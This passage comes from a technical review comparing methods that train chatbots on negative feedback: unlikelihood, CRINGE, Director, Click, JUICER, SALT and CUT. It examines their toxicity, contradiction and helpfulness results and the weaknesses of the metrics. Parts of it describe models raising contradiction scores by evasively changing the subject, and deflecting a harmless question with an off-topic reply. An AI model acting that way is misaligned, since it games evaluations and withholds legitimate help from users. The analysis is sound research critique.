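Perspective also rates repeated CRINGE as much less toxic than the ordinary model, so the gain isn't confined to the classifier it trained against. But its lead over Director, which was 4.7 points under the original classifier, shrinks under Perspective to 1.9 points on the validation data and disappears on the test data. Perspective is more lenient and scores both methods near its maximum, so it can't separate them well. Repeated CRINGE may also have gained a few points under the original classifier because it was trained against that classifier. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

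People were stricter than the two programs used to evaluate the replies. Arora and colleagues showed human raters 150 randomly chosen prompts, each with one reply from Director and one from the ordinary model.

| | Safe, human raters | Safe, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 54 of 150 (36%) | 60.7% |
| Director | 107 of 150 (71%) | 90.3% or 93.3% |

For both models, the classifier accepted about 20 percentage points more of the replies than people did. With 150 samples, the human figures have a margin of error of around 8 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the classifier's estimate of the improvement, 30 to 33 points, was close to the human estimate of 35. Its scores seem to be useful for comparing models but to greatly overstate how often a model is safe. People still judged more than a quarter of Director's replies to abuse to be unsafe.

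The raters also compared the two replies in each pair. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the ordinary model's 17 times, and called the other 66 pairs ties.

Adolphs and colleagues report no human evaluation, so the 99.9% has no such correction. Some offensive replies are hard to identify because they contain no offensive words. For example, the ordinary model replied "that's exactly what I was going to say" to an obscene insult. A classifier can only detect the problem by considering both messages together, but most of the labelled safety data consists of single comments.

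### Evasive replies

A chatbot can also avoid toxicity by saying very little. Adolphs and colleagues print CRINGE's replies to three abusive prompts, and all three replies begin with "I'm sorry". CRINGE answered the obscene insult with "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?" and added that it has a cat. This is an improvement on Director, which answered the same prompt with an obscenity, but the reply has almost nothing to do with the prompt.

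Arora and colleagues noticed the same tendency in Director. They write that its safe replies can be generic or off topic, and that this might be a good strategy. That seems right for abuse, since few people would want a chatbot to engage closely with a string of insults, and a patient person would probably change the subject politely.

Evasive replies are harder to defend in the contradiction test, where the conversations are friendly. A question about the other person's hobbies cannot contradict anything, so a model can raise its score by asking more questions and answering fewer. The printed replies suggest that this happened, and the table shows how many of them contain a question.

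| Method | CRINGE paper, 3 conversations | Director paper, 4 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | 1 | – |
| Director | 2 | 3 |
| CRINGE, one round | 2 | – |
| CRINGE, repeated | 3 | – |

In one conversation, a speaker admits to being in jail for stealing gum, and the partner asks about the time before. Repeated CRINGE continues the speaker's side with "I stole... I got in trouble. What about you? What do you do?" In another, two people are daydreaming about flying over a traffic jam. Director generates "What else do you like to do in your free time?", while the ordinary model's reply is that it would be nice. In a third, Director answers a question about a breakfast with a reply that it was delicious, followed by a question about what the other person does for a living.

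Seven conversations picked by the researchers are far too few to measure anything, and some of the questions may come from a decoding rule. Adolphs and colleagues required every reply to have at least 20 tokens, so a model that generates "I'm sorry you feel that way" has to add more text. The ordinary model asked fewer questions, however, so the rule probably doesn't explain all of them.

F1 would not show that a model is wrongly changing the subject to pets, and might even be higher when it does, because the people who wrote the ConvAI2 conversations had instructions to get to know each other and spent much of the time asking about pets, jobs and hobbies. F1 is a weak check anyway, since the nonsense sentence from the ConvAI2 competition scores higher than every model in the main table.

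Dinan and colleagues had warned about this after the competition, concluding that automatic scores overlook the balance between asking and answering questions, which matters to the people in a conversation. Neither paper reports a count of questions, though counting them in a few thousand replies would have been easy.

### Choosing between given sentences

Li and colleagues had tested unlikelihood on contradictions three years earlier, using a test that a model cannot pass by changing the subject. They gave the model a statement and two possible continuations, one of which contradicted the statement, and recorded which continuation was more likely under the model, as measured by lower perplexity.

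The sentences came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset built from ConvAI2-style conversations. Crowdworkers had tagged each sentence with the fact it expresses, and a procedure compared the tags to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Li and colleagues used about 310,000 acceptable pairs for ordinary training and applied unlikelihood to every word of about 110,000 contradictions. They then repeated the test with a full conversation in place of the single statement.

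Some of the sentences that follow from the statement come from the same conversation. Others are only tagged as following from it, and these are noisier. The table gives results for both kinds where the researchers tested them.

| Continuation | Chosen over a contradiction, ordinary | Chosen, unlikelihood | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After one statement** | | | | |
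| Follows, same conversation | 72% | 96% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Follows, by tags only | 41% | 85% | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 18% | 78% | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradiction | – | – | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| **After a full conversation** | | | | |
| Follows, by tags only | 66.5% | 89.0% | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral | 36.8% | 69.8% | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Contradiction | – | – | 35.9 | 63.5 |

Random guessing would be right half the time. After one statement, the ordinary model ranked a contradiction above a neutral sentence 82% of the time, probably because a contradiction repeats most of the statement's words. Unlikelihood training reversed this tendency, and perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

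The individual examples are the most convincing evidence. After a statement containing "I do not like running", the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. When the statement contained "I do like running" instead, the perplexity of "I love running" fell from 26.2 to 3.1 and that of "I despise running" rose from 42.8 to 247.1. If the loss had merely suppressed the words in flagged sentences, "love" would have become less likely in both cases, so the model had learned to take the context into account, at least when it had many closely matched examples of both kinds.

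Training still made some acceptable sentences less likely. After one statement, the perplexity of those that follow only by their tags rose from 17.5 to 26.6, even though the training data included such sentences as good examples. They look a lot like contradictions, so the penalty probably affected them too. With full conversations, both kinds of acceptable sentence became more likely, but the perplexity of contradictions only nearly doubled, compared with a twentyfold rise after one statement.

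This experiment is missing the same control as the later ones, because the ordinary model was not trained on the acceptable Dialogue NLI pairs. It also never required the model to write a reply. A model that ranks "I love running" below "I despise running" may still contradict itself when it writes a sentence unlike either.

### A comparison by another team

Overlapping groups of researchers at Meta ran all the tests described so far. In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University compared the three methods with their own, and two of the three did badly.

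The toxicity experiments used Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a set of conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot say something unsafe and then labelled each message. The model was again a small BlenderBot. It wrote 25 replies to each conversation, choosing words at random from the likely candidates. The toxicity score is the share of conversations in which a classifier rejected at least one of the 25 replies. This is much stricter than judging a single reply, since a model that gave a toxic reply 2.4% of the time in every conversation would score 0.45.

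The comparison also includes the control that the earlier experiments lacked, a model trained on the good replies alone.

| Method | Toxicity, test | Toxicity, validation | Perplexity of replies | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies only | 0.450 | 0.507 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 0.510 | 6.3 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE, one round | 0.437 | 0.512 | 9.1 | 0.42 |
| Director | 0.164 | 0.206 | 7.9 | 0.26 |
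| Click | 0.084 | 0.110 | 6.5 | 0.49 |

(A larger BlenderBot measured the perplexity. The last column is the number of different word pairs in the 25 replies, adjusted for length, so a low value means that the replies resemble one another.)

Unlikelihood and CRINGE did no better than ordinary training on good replies, and both made the text less fluent by this measure. On these results, neither method gained anything from the toxic half of the data. The acceptable examples might therefore also account for much of the improvement in the Meta experiments.

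But the experiment's setup limits what the failure shows. Both losses weaken as a flagged word becomes rare, so they never quite eliminate it, and the random sampling used here can still pick it. The Meta models used beam search, which seldom picks rare words. Zheng and colleagues also used low weights, an alpha of 0.1 for unlikelihood and 0.2 for CRINGE, and tried nothing above 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. Adolphs and colleagues tried CRINGE weights from 0.5 to 5 in their safety test. CRINGE was also trained for only one round, without the step that had raised its score to 99.9%.

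Director reduced toxicity by almost two thirds here, but a few safe phrases dominate its replies because its classifier had so much weight in decoding. The researchers set this weight (gamma) to 10, twice the value that Arora and colleagues had used, and the candidate weights also included 15 and 20.

One of those phrases is "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", which appears repeatedly in the printed examples, followed by a random topic. When someone remarked that surfers get hurt doing stupid things, Director's reply suggested talking about Mountain Dew. When someone asked the unlikelihood model whether it liked people of all races, its reply suggested the poet Philip Larkin. The model trained only on good replies answered the question with "I do."

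This is a clear case of over-suppression, since the question was harmless and had an obvious answer. But the penalty on flagged replies isn't the only cause. The bots in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue already used the same line to escape difficult conversations, and it counts as a good reply there. The model trained only on good replies also used it, offering to discuss kittens after the remark about surfing. Ordinary training on evasive examples will teach a model to be evasive, even without a penalty on flagged replies.

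Click itself works on whole replies. The model writes 20 replies to each prompt and a classifier labels them. Each bad reply is then paired with a good one that the model finds slightly less likely. Training minimizes

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m + \log P(\text{bad reply}) - \log P(\text{good reply})\right)$$

where m is a margin, set to 20 for this test, and P is the probability of the entire reply. The loss reaches 0 once the good reply is about 485 million times as likely as the bad one, which is less extreme than it sounds for a product of many word probabilities.

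Until the margin is reached, training pushes down each word of the bad reply as reversed training does, and this push is weak on predictable words such as "are" in "You are so stupid". If the good reply is "You are so right", the pushes on the three shared words cancel exactly, so training affects only the last word. The margin keeps the process from continuing without limit, much as He and Glass's stopping rule did.

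Pairing each bad reply with the least likely good one raised the toxicity score from 0.084 to 0.200, presumably because training then promoted some poor replies. A second round of training on new replies lowered toxicity further, to 0.056, while perplexity rose from 6.5 to 7.7.

Click's lead over the other methods is open to the same objection as repeated CRINGE's, because the same classifier labelled Click's training replies and scored its final ones. That classifier agreed with human labels only 82% of the time, whereas the other methods learned from the human labels directly. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to compare replies to 100 prompts, and the crowdworkers also judged Click's replies less toxic than those of each competitor.

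The same crowdworkers saw hardly any difference in fluency or relevance between Click and Director. They rated Click's reply more fluent in 19% of comparisons and Director's in 17%, and they rated each method's reply more relevant in 21%. Director's lack of variety evidently didn't bother them, but each worker saw only one reply per method for a prompt, which gave them little chance to notice repeated phrases.

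## Experiments with feedback from people chatting to a bot

Toxicity and contradiction are fairly well-defined faults, but a thumbs-down during a chat may mean that the reply was rude, false, off topic or unhelpful. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected tens of thousands of such flags, along with more detailed feedback on the same replies. Training on the flags alone increased the share of replies that people accepted from two chatbots, and combining the flags with the detailed feedback increased it most.

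### Collecting the feedback

The researchers asked 152 crowdworkers what they would like a chatbot with internet access to do. The workers suggested 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. Crowdworkers then each picked one of two tasks and tried to complete it by chatting to a bot. After each of the bot's replies, they gave feedback in up to four steps.

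1. They marked the reply as good or bad.
2. If it was bad, they told the bot in their own words what was wrong.
3. They chose a cause from a list: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else.
4. They supplied the remedy, which was a better query, the relevant part of the results, or a better reply.

The bot then used the new query or passage in its next turn. If the person had written a better reply, the program inserted it as the bot's next turn. Without these corrections, a poor bot would have stayed stuck on its first mistake and people would have given up. At the end, the person rated the bot out of 5.

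Xu and colleagues named the dataset FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search) and report that collecting it took about six months and more than 700 crowdworkers. The parts listed in their table add up to about 22,300 conversations, but they give the total as over 14,000 in the text. The lower figure matches the sum without the first round of data, so the counts for the second round may already include the first.

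One example shows that a flag alone doesn't identify what the bot did wrong. A person asks "What's happening in F1 these days?", meaning the motor racing. The bot searches for the F1 metric and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. The reply is a fair summary of what the bot found, but the search was wrong. A method that copies the flag to every word would penalize "metric" and "classification" and do nothing about the search query. People blamed the search query for 28% of the 18,655 bad replies in the first round of training data, the use of the results for 37% and something else for 35%.

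### What flags alone achieved

Xu and colleagues tested two bots, each with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot 2 searches the internet and writes a reply from the pages it finds. SeeKeR also searches, but it writes out the relevant information before turning it into a reply. This extra step made it much better than BlenderBot 2 before any training on the feedback.

The experiments included three methods that need only the good-or-bad marks. Director and reranking work as in the earlier experiments, and a separate classifier with 311 million parameters does the reranking. The third method, reward-based learning, has the bot write several replies to each message in the training data, then trains it to imitate the one that the classifier scores highest. Crowdworkers chatted to the resulting bots and marked their replies as before. The bots' scores come from these marks, which avoids the problem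 of using the same classifier to label the training data and judge the results.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2, good replies | BlenderBot 2, rating | SeeKeR, good replies | SeeKeR, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Flags, reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Flags, reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Flags, Director | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
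| Written feedback | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Module-level feedback | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Module-level feedback and flags, Director | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

Trained on flags alone, Director raised the share of good replies by 4.6 percentage points for BlenderBot 2 and 6.2 for SeeKeR. It beat reranking by just under two points on both bots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to reranking needing at least one good candidate reply to choose from. This lead is less certain than the gain over the starting models, because the significance tests compare each method only with its starting model and Xu and colleagues don't report how many conversations each result is based on.

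The percentages probably understate how good the bots were. In every row of the paper's results, the good replies and the three kinds of bad reply add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall almost equals the share of replies for which people chose "something else". After those replies, the person's own suggestion could become the bot's next turn, so the totals seem to include these inserted turns without counting them as good or bad. Leaving them out would raise BlenderBot 2 to 40.5% good replies and its Director version to 45.3%, nearly the same gain as in the paper's figures.

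The average rating did not rise with Director, going from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR. Some of this may be noise, since each conversation produces only one rating but about seven replies to mark. The help that people gave after each bad reply may also have narrowed the differences between bots. Other crowdworkers who checked the FITS conversations found that 90.4% of the tasks were completed, so even a poor bot usually completed its task. But ratings rose clearly with some other kinds of feedback, so this test can detect an improvement. With flags alone, people accepted a larger share of the replies, but there is no sign that they thought better of the whole conversation.

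### Flags compared with fuller feedback

People can flag a reply with one click, but correcting it takes thought and typing. BlenderBot 2 gave 40.3% good replies after training on corrections and 37.8% with Director, while SeeKeR did better with Director, at 55.5% compared with 52.2% after training on corrections. The first round of training data has far more marked replies (38,523) than corrected ones (6,601).

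Written feedback did worse than corrections on both bots, but more because of the method than the feedback itself. The researchers trained the bot to output the person's complaint, with a special marker to distinguish it from an ordinary reply. They hoped that predicting complaints would teach the bot something useful about replies. This is a very indirect way to use a sentence such as "Search was the wrong type of F1, not racing!", which nearly states the correct answer.

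Module-level feedback adds better search queries and relevant passages to the corrected replies, so that each part of the system is trained on corrections to its own output. It reduced the share of BlenderBot 2's replies with a bad search query from 12.1% to 8.4%, while Director with flags alone reduced it to 11.4%. BlenderBot 2 writes its queries with a separate network, so flags on replies don't directly improve the queries.

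Director can combine the module-level feedback, which trains the parts of the system that search and write, with the flags, which train the classifier layer. On BlenderBot 2, the combination gained 13.8 points over the untrained bot, about the sum of the separate gains (8.8 and 4.6). On SeeKeR it gained 9.8 points, less than the sum of the separate gains (7.4 and 6.2), so the two kinds of feedback partly corrected the same mistakes. The released version of Xu and colleagues' combined SeeKeR model uses a decoding gamma of 1.0, a tenth of the value that made Director so repetitive in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

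Xu and colleagues also retrained the combined SeeKeR model on the second round of data, which came from conversations with the improved bots. F1 rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points on each of the three sets of evaluation examples. The second round was almost twice as large, so the gain may have come from the extra data rather than from feedback on newer mistakes.

Feedback on small bots may also help larger ones. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, learned from the module-level feedback and other dialogue datasets, and people marked 64.8% of its replies as good. OPT-175B, a language model of the same size without this training, reached 43.0% when the researchers put a few examples in its prompt. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the other dialogue data, or test training on bare flags.

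### Unlikelihood and CRINGE on the same data

Adolphs and colleagues later trained BlenderBot 2 on FITS with unlikelihood, CRINGE and their own versions of Director. They evaluated the models only by automatic scores, comparing each reply with one a person had written at the same point in the conversation. They used 684 validation examples, 1,453 test examples on topics that also occur in the training data, and 1,366 test examples on new topics. The averages in the table cover all three sets.

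| Method | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics | F1, average | Perplexity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| Reranking | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.0 | – |
| Director, from Xu and colleagues | 16.2 | 17.6 | 16.7 | – |
| Director, retrained | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| Director, shared layer | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
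| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

Every method that used the flags scored higher than the original bot. But, as in the toxicity test, no model was trained only on the good replies. The two rows for the full Director give weak evidence that imitating good replies added little to it. In the version from Xu and colleagues, the FITS replies trained only the classifier layer. In the retrained version, the good replies also trained the language-model layer, but the average F1 was only 0.1 higher. The two versions may also differ in other ways.

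CRINGE leads unlikelihood by 0.3 points, which is too little to show which is better. If the F1 of individual replies has a standard deviation of 12 points, which is a plausible guess, the average over all 3,503 examples has a standard error of 0.2 points, and a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. Adolphs and colleagues report that each method's three best settings gave fairly stable scores, but those runs were all scored on the same examples, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking would hold on others.

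Even a reliable difference in F1 would not show which bot people prefer, because F1 often did not match the results of the human evaluation by Xu and colleagues. When they trained SeeKeR with Director on flags alone, F1 stayed at 18.2 on familiar topics and fell from 20.8 to 20.7 on new ones, but the share of replies that people marked as good rose by 6.2 percentage points. For BlenderBot 2, adding module-level feedback to the flags lowered Director's F1 on new topics from 17.6 to 16.0, while the share of good replies rose from 37.8% to 47.0%. The F1 gap of 0.3 between unlikelihood and CRINGE is therefore almost no evidence of which is better, and the gap of about a point between Director and CRINGE is not much stronger evidence.

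Perplexity ranks the methods differently. Unlikelihood is first at 9.1, while repeated CRINGE, at 10.8, is worse than the original bot. The retrained Director's 9.4 is not fully comparable, because Director also uses its classifier when generating replies. Of these methods, human judges evaluated only Director on this dataset, so it is unclear whether unlikelihood and CRINGE are better or worse than Director.

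The second round of CRINGE raised F1 from 17.5 to 18.0 on familiar topics but lowered it from 18.4 to 17.8 on new ones. Adolphs and colleagues suspect some overfitting. A fall of 0.6 could be chance, but perplexity on the new topics also rose, from 9.6 to 11.6 (the original bot's was 9.3), so performance on them probably did get worse. In the toxicity test, a second round had seemed to improve the bot with almost no downside. Developers who repeat the process on general conversation should check the results on topics missing from the training data.

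The few printed replies suggest that training on flags made these models answer more directly, the opposite of what seemed to happen in the contradiction test. In all three FITS conversations that Adolphs and colleagues print, the original BlenderBot 2 asks a question instead of answering. When someone asks about good studio monitors, it asks what kind of music they listen to. The unlikelihood, Director and repeated CRINGE models ask no questions in these conversations, probably because people who want help flag a bot that doesn't provide any. Whether training on flags produces an evasive bot may depend more on what people flag than on the loss.

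More direct answers are not always better. For example, when one person asks for a good destination that few people visit, repeated CRINGE recommends "non-tourist" places such as Rome, London and Venice, which all draw many tourists.

### Turning complaints into examples

A developer can also use a complaint to write a better reply and train the bot on that. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, automated this with a system called JUICER. They designed it for a public chatbot, whose users seldom rate messages (people flagged or approved about 5% to 6% of BlenderBot 3's) but may well say what annoyed them. To imitate this, they kept all the written feedback in the FITS training data but kept the good-or-bad marks and corrected replies for only 20% of the data. This left 7,768 marked replies, 1,376 of them with corrections.

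The system works in four steps.

1. Train a classifier to recognize bad replies, and train a second model, the corrector, to turn a bad reply and the person's complaint into a better reply.
2. Use the classifier to label the other 80% of the replies.
3. For each bad reply, have the corrector write 60 new versions and keep the one that the classifier scores highest.
4. Train BlenderBot 2 on the good replies and the corrected ones.

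In one example, the bot says that the Wars of the Roses were fought between the English and the French. The person answers that this doesn't look right and doesn't match the search results. The corrector, which can also read relevant search results, writes that the wars were between two royal families, York and Lancaster. Complaints brought its corrections closer to those that people had written. On new topics, the F1 between the two was 21.8 with the complaint and 19.0 without it.

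Some complaints are not useful for this purpose. "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a bad reply but doesn't suggest a better one. Shi and colleagues therefore measured how similar each complaint was to the bot's next message in the recorded conversation, reasoning that a bot can act on a clear complaint, and kept the about 62% that were most similar. This filter made little difference in the human evaluation, where people marked 41.9% of replies as good with it and 41.4% without it.

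The table compares JUICER with Director and with training on corrected replies. All the models start from BlenderBot 2.

| Training | Marks and corrections available | Good replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Corrected replies | 20% | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 20% | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER and Director | 20% | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| Director, flags only | 100% | 37.8% | 3.07 |
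| Corrected replies | 100% | 40.3% | 3.37 |
| Director, flags and module-level feedback | 100% | 47.0% | 3.38 |

JUICER's share of good replies was 4.1 percentage points higher than that of Director alone, although Director had five times as many marks. However, JUICER also had the written complaints about all the bad replies. Simply training on 1,376 corrected replies gave 39.4% good replies, slightly more than Director achieved with 38,523 marks. The difference is small and Director got better ratings, but a developer who can persuade a few users to write a better reply may gain as much from them as from a far larger number of marks.

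It is unclear how much of JUICER's gain comes from the automatic corrections. A version trained without them, on the human corrections and the replies that the classifier had labelled as good, had an F1 of 17.9 on new topics, compared with 18.5 for the full system. Shi and colleagues report no human evaluation of that version.

Comparing JUICER with and without Director comes close to the control that other experiments lacked. JUICER alone already imitates good replies and ignores the bad ones. Adding Director, which also uses the bad replies to train a classifier layer, raised the share of good replies by another 3.6 points. F1 on new topics fell from 18.5 to 17.7, another case in which it didn't match people's judgments. Xu and colleagues also saw gains when they added flags to module-level feedback, of 5.0 points on BlenderBot 2 and 2.4 on SeeKeR. So flags still helped bots that had already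 learned from better examples, though by less than the roughly 13 points that the best combinations gained in total on BlenderBot 2.

### Sparing the words that a correction keeps

A correction also partly shows which words were bad. Shi and colleagues describe a bot that says "I like watermelons too! Have you heard of Harry Styles?" The person's correction keeps the first sentence and replaces the second with a remark about watermelons in drinks. Ordinary Director labels every word of the original reply as bad, including "I like watermelons too!"

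Shi and colleagues therefore tried a variant that gives a good label to any word of the bad reply that also occurs in the correction. These made up 28.4% of the words in bad replies, and most were not punctuation or very common words. The share of good replies rose from 45.5% to 47.8%, but the average rating fell from 3.34 to 3.25. When they repeated the comparison without filtering the complaints, the share rose from 44.6% to 45.5% and the rating from 3.40 to 3.48. The gain in good replies is small but appears both times, which is some evidence that copying a flag to every word does harm. The rule is crude because a word can be harmless in one reply and wrong in the other, and applying the rule requires a correction for each bad reply. Other researchers have used written critiques to locate the bad words.

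### How much the classifier depends on complaints

JUICER's classifier did well on FITS mainly because its input included the person's next message. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good replies and on bad ones, was 95.8% on the test data. When the input was only the conversation and the bot's reply, balanced accuracy fell to 74.5%.

The lower figure applies whenever a classifier labels replies that the bot has just written, since nobody has reacted to them yet. This is a problem for JUICER when it chooses among the corrector's 60 versions of a reply. The classifier approved at least one version for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies, but this is weak evidence that the chosen versions were good, because the classifier makes mistakes and had 60 versions of each reply to approve or reject. The second round of CRINGE has the same problem. If the classifier that Adolphs and colleagues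 used on FITS was about as accurate, roughly a quarter of its labels could have been wrong, which might be another reason for the poorer results on new topics.

The high figure depends on how the researchers collected FITS, because crowdworkers had to write a complaint after every bad reply. Shi and colleagues also tested the classifier, without further training, on 923 replies from public conversations with BlenderBot 3, whose users were free to ignore a bad reply or change the subject. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 59.7% when it was given the user's next message and 56.6% when it wasn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

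## Experiments where the feedback shows which words were wrong

When a thumbs-down applies to a whole reply, training penalizes "the", "is" and any correct facts along with the mistake. Critiques, edits and error marks help locate the mistake, and several teams have used them to apply a negative loss only to the wrong words. In experiments that compare the two approaches, the selective penalty usually works better. The evidence that it reduces over-suppression is weaker, because hardly anyone has measured which harmless words became rarer.

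### One sentence, three kinds of feedback

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained a model on corrections to model-written summaries, using a method called SALT (Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training). In one of their examples, a model summarizes a medical consultation as "patient takes one aspirin daily", and the doctor corrects this to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

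A reply-level flag penalizes all five words. SALT instead lines up the two sentences with an algorithm originally designed for comparing proteins. "Patient" and "aspirin" appear in both, so they get ordinary training. "Takes", "one" and "daily" have no match and get the unlikelihood loss. The corrected sentence gets ordinary training too. (The printed formula applies unlikelihood to the words the editor added, but this contradicts the paper's description and is presumably a misprint.)

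A critique doesn't come with a second sentence to compare. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, get around this with Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT). They run the model over the flawed answer twice, once with the real critique in the prompt and once with false praise. Each prompt requests an answer that fits the judgment, so the words that provoked the criticism should be more likely with the critique than with the praise. CUT flags a word if

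$$p_{\text{critique}} > \lambda\, p_{\text{praise}}$$

where λ is 1.1 or 1.2. Flagged words get the unlikelihood loss, multiplied by alpha and by a power of $p_{\text{critique}}$. All other words get ordinary training.

The table shows the push on each word's logit. The probabilities are invented, λ is 1.1, and alpha and the power are both 1.

| Word | Probability, no feedback | With critique | With praise | Push, reply-level flag | Push, edit | Push, critique |
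|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| takes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| one | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| aspirin | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| daily | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |

The reply-level flag pushes hardest on the harmless word "patient", while the critique singles out "takes", where the sentence went wrong. But the result is sensitive to small changes. If the critique mentions aspirin and this raises the probability of "aspirin" from 0.82 to 0.90, CUT flags that word too and pushes it by −0.72, more than twice as hard as "takes".

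Both selective methods also train the model to write words that follow the mistake. SALT trains it to write "aspirin" after "patient takes one", and CUT trains it to write "one" and "daily". This does no harm if the model stops writing "takes" here, but if it still writes "takes", the rest of the false sentence becomes more likely.

The edit also supplies the words that should gain the probability taken from the wrong ones, which unlikelihood alone does not specify. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) criticizes token-level losses for this omission and reports disfluent text in 1.1% and 5.4% of outputs from existing methods.

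### Results from critiques

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on 1,317 answers, all flawed, with written critiques. They also trained its chat version, which Meta had already taught to follow instructions. GPT-4 then compared both models' answers to new questions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions.

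| Training | Base model, win rate | Base model, TruthfulQA | Chat model, win rate | Chat model, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 36.3% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Write the answer, then its critique | 7.1% | 34.3% | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| Write the answer when given its critique | 10.2% | 35.6% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| Write a revised answer | 4.0% | 37.0% | 79.3% | 45.7% |
| Prefer the revised answer (DPO) | 3.1% | 41.8% | 83.2% | 51.5% |
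| CUT | 61.1% | 49.3% | 90.7% | 52.6% |

Much of the jump from 1.9% to 61.1% must come from learning to answer questions at all, because the base model could barely follow instructions. The chat model's gain of 9.6 points is better evidence of correcting mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the chat model's lead over DPO was only about a point.

Xu and colleagues also tried applying unlikelihood to every word of the flawed answers. Training failed to converge and the model scored 0, both on TruthfulQA and on a separate summarization task. The TruthfulQA failure is unsurprising, because there were no good answers in the training data to restore the probability of ordinary words. But the summarization data did include good examples, and training still failed. Reply-level unlikelihood worked well enough in the dialogue experiments, so whether it works probably depends on the weight of the penalty and the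 amount of good text.

In another test, Xu and colleagues removed the part of the loss that treats flagged and unflagged words differently. The chat model's TruthfulQA score fell to 39.0%, below its starting score. They credit the unlikelihood penalty with preventing false answers, but this test also removed the ordinary training on correct words. Skipping the flagged words while still training on the correct ones would have separated the two effects.

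CUT also worked on the chat model's own answers. In each round, GPT-4 criticized the model's answers to 1,000 new instructions, and CUT trained the model on those answers and criticisms. The win rate reached 91.7% after four rounds and fell to 90.7% in the fifth.

### Results from edits

Yao and colleagues took their feedback from doctors and medical scribes, who were already correcting the summaries that a small model, T5-small, wrote from recorded consultations. The training set contained 1,279 summaries with their edited versions, from seven doctors. The edits changed only about 6% of the words, so flagging a whole summary as bad would have mislabeled nearly all of its words.

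ROUGE-1 in the table measures word overlap with the reference summary, much like generation F1. The other score measures overlap in medical terms. The original data are the summaries the model was first trained on.

| Training | Edited notes, ROUGE-1 | Edited notes, medical terms | Original data, ROUGE-1 | Original data, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the edits | – | – | 36.1 | 49.0 |
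| Edited summaries only | 57.8 | 61.0 | 34.3 | 46.5 |
| Model's summaries only, with penalty | 57.6 | 61.1 | 34.5 | 46.6 |
| Both (SALT) | 58.4 | 62.1 | 34.8 | 47.1 |
| SALT, with original data mixed in | 60.4 | 63.4 | 36.3 | 48.7 |

Using the model's own summaries as well as the edited ones added 0.6 points of word overlap. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the gain is modest at best. Mixing in original data made a bigger difference, but most of that came from ordinary training, which alone reached 59.6 on the edited notes. SALT's summaries did better in a GPT-4 comparison on 500 edited notes, but privacy rules prevented human raters from checking them.

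With T5-large, the penalty lowered word overlap on the edited notes from 64.3 to 63.5. The edits corrected T5-small's summaries, so many of the penalized words may be mistakes that T5-large wouldn't make.

Yao and colleagues came closer than most to measuring over-suppression by counting how often new summaries contained words that editors had removed, added or kept. Compared with training on edited summaries alone, SALT produced 5% fewer of the removed words and 3% more of the kept ones, but also 7% fewer of the added ones. Among medical terms, it produced 1% fewer of the removed ones, 7% more of the added ones and 3% more of the kept ones. Even a selective penalty therefore seems to suppress some useful words, though perhaps not the most important ones.

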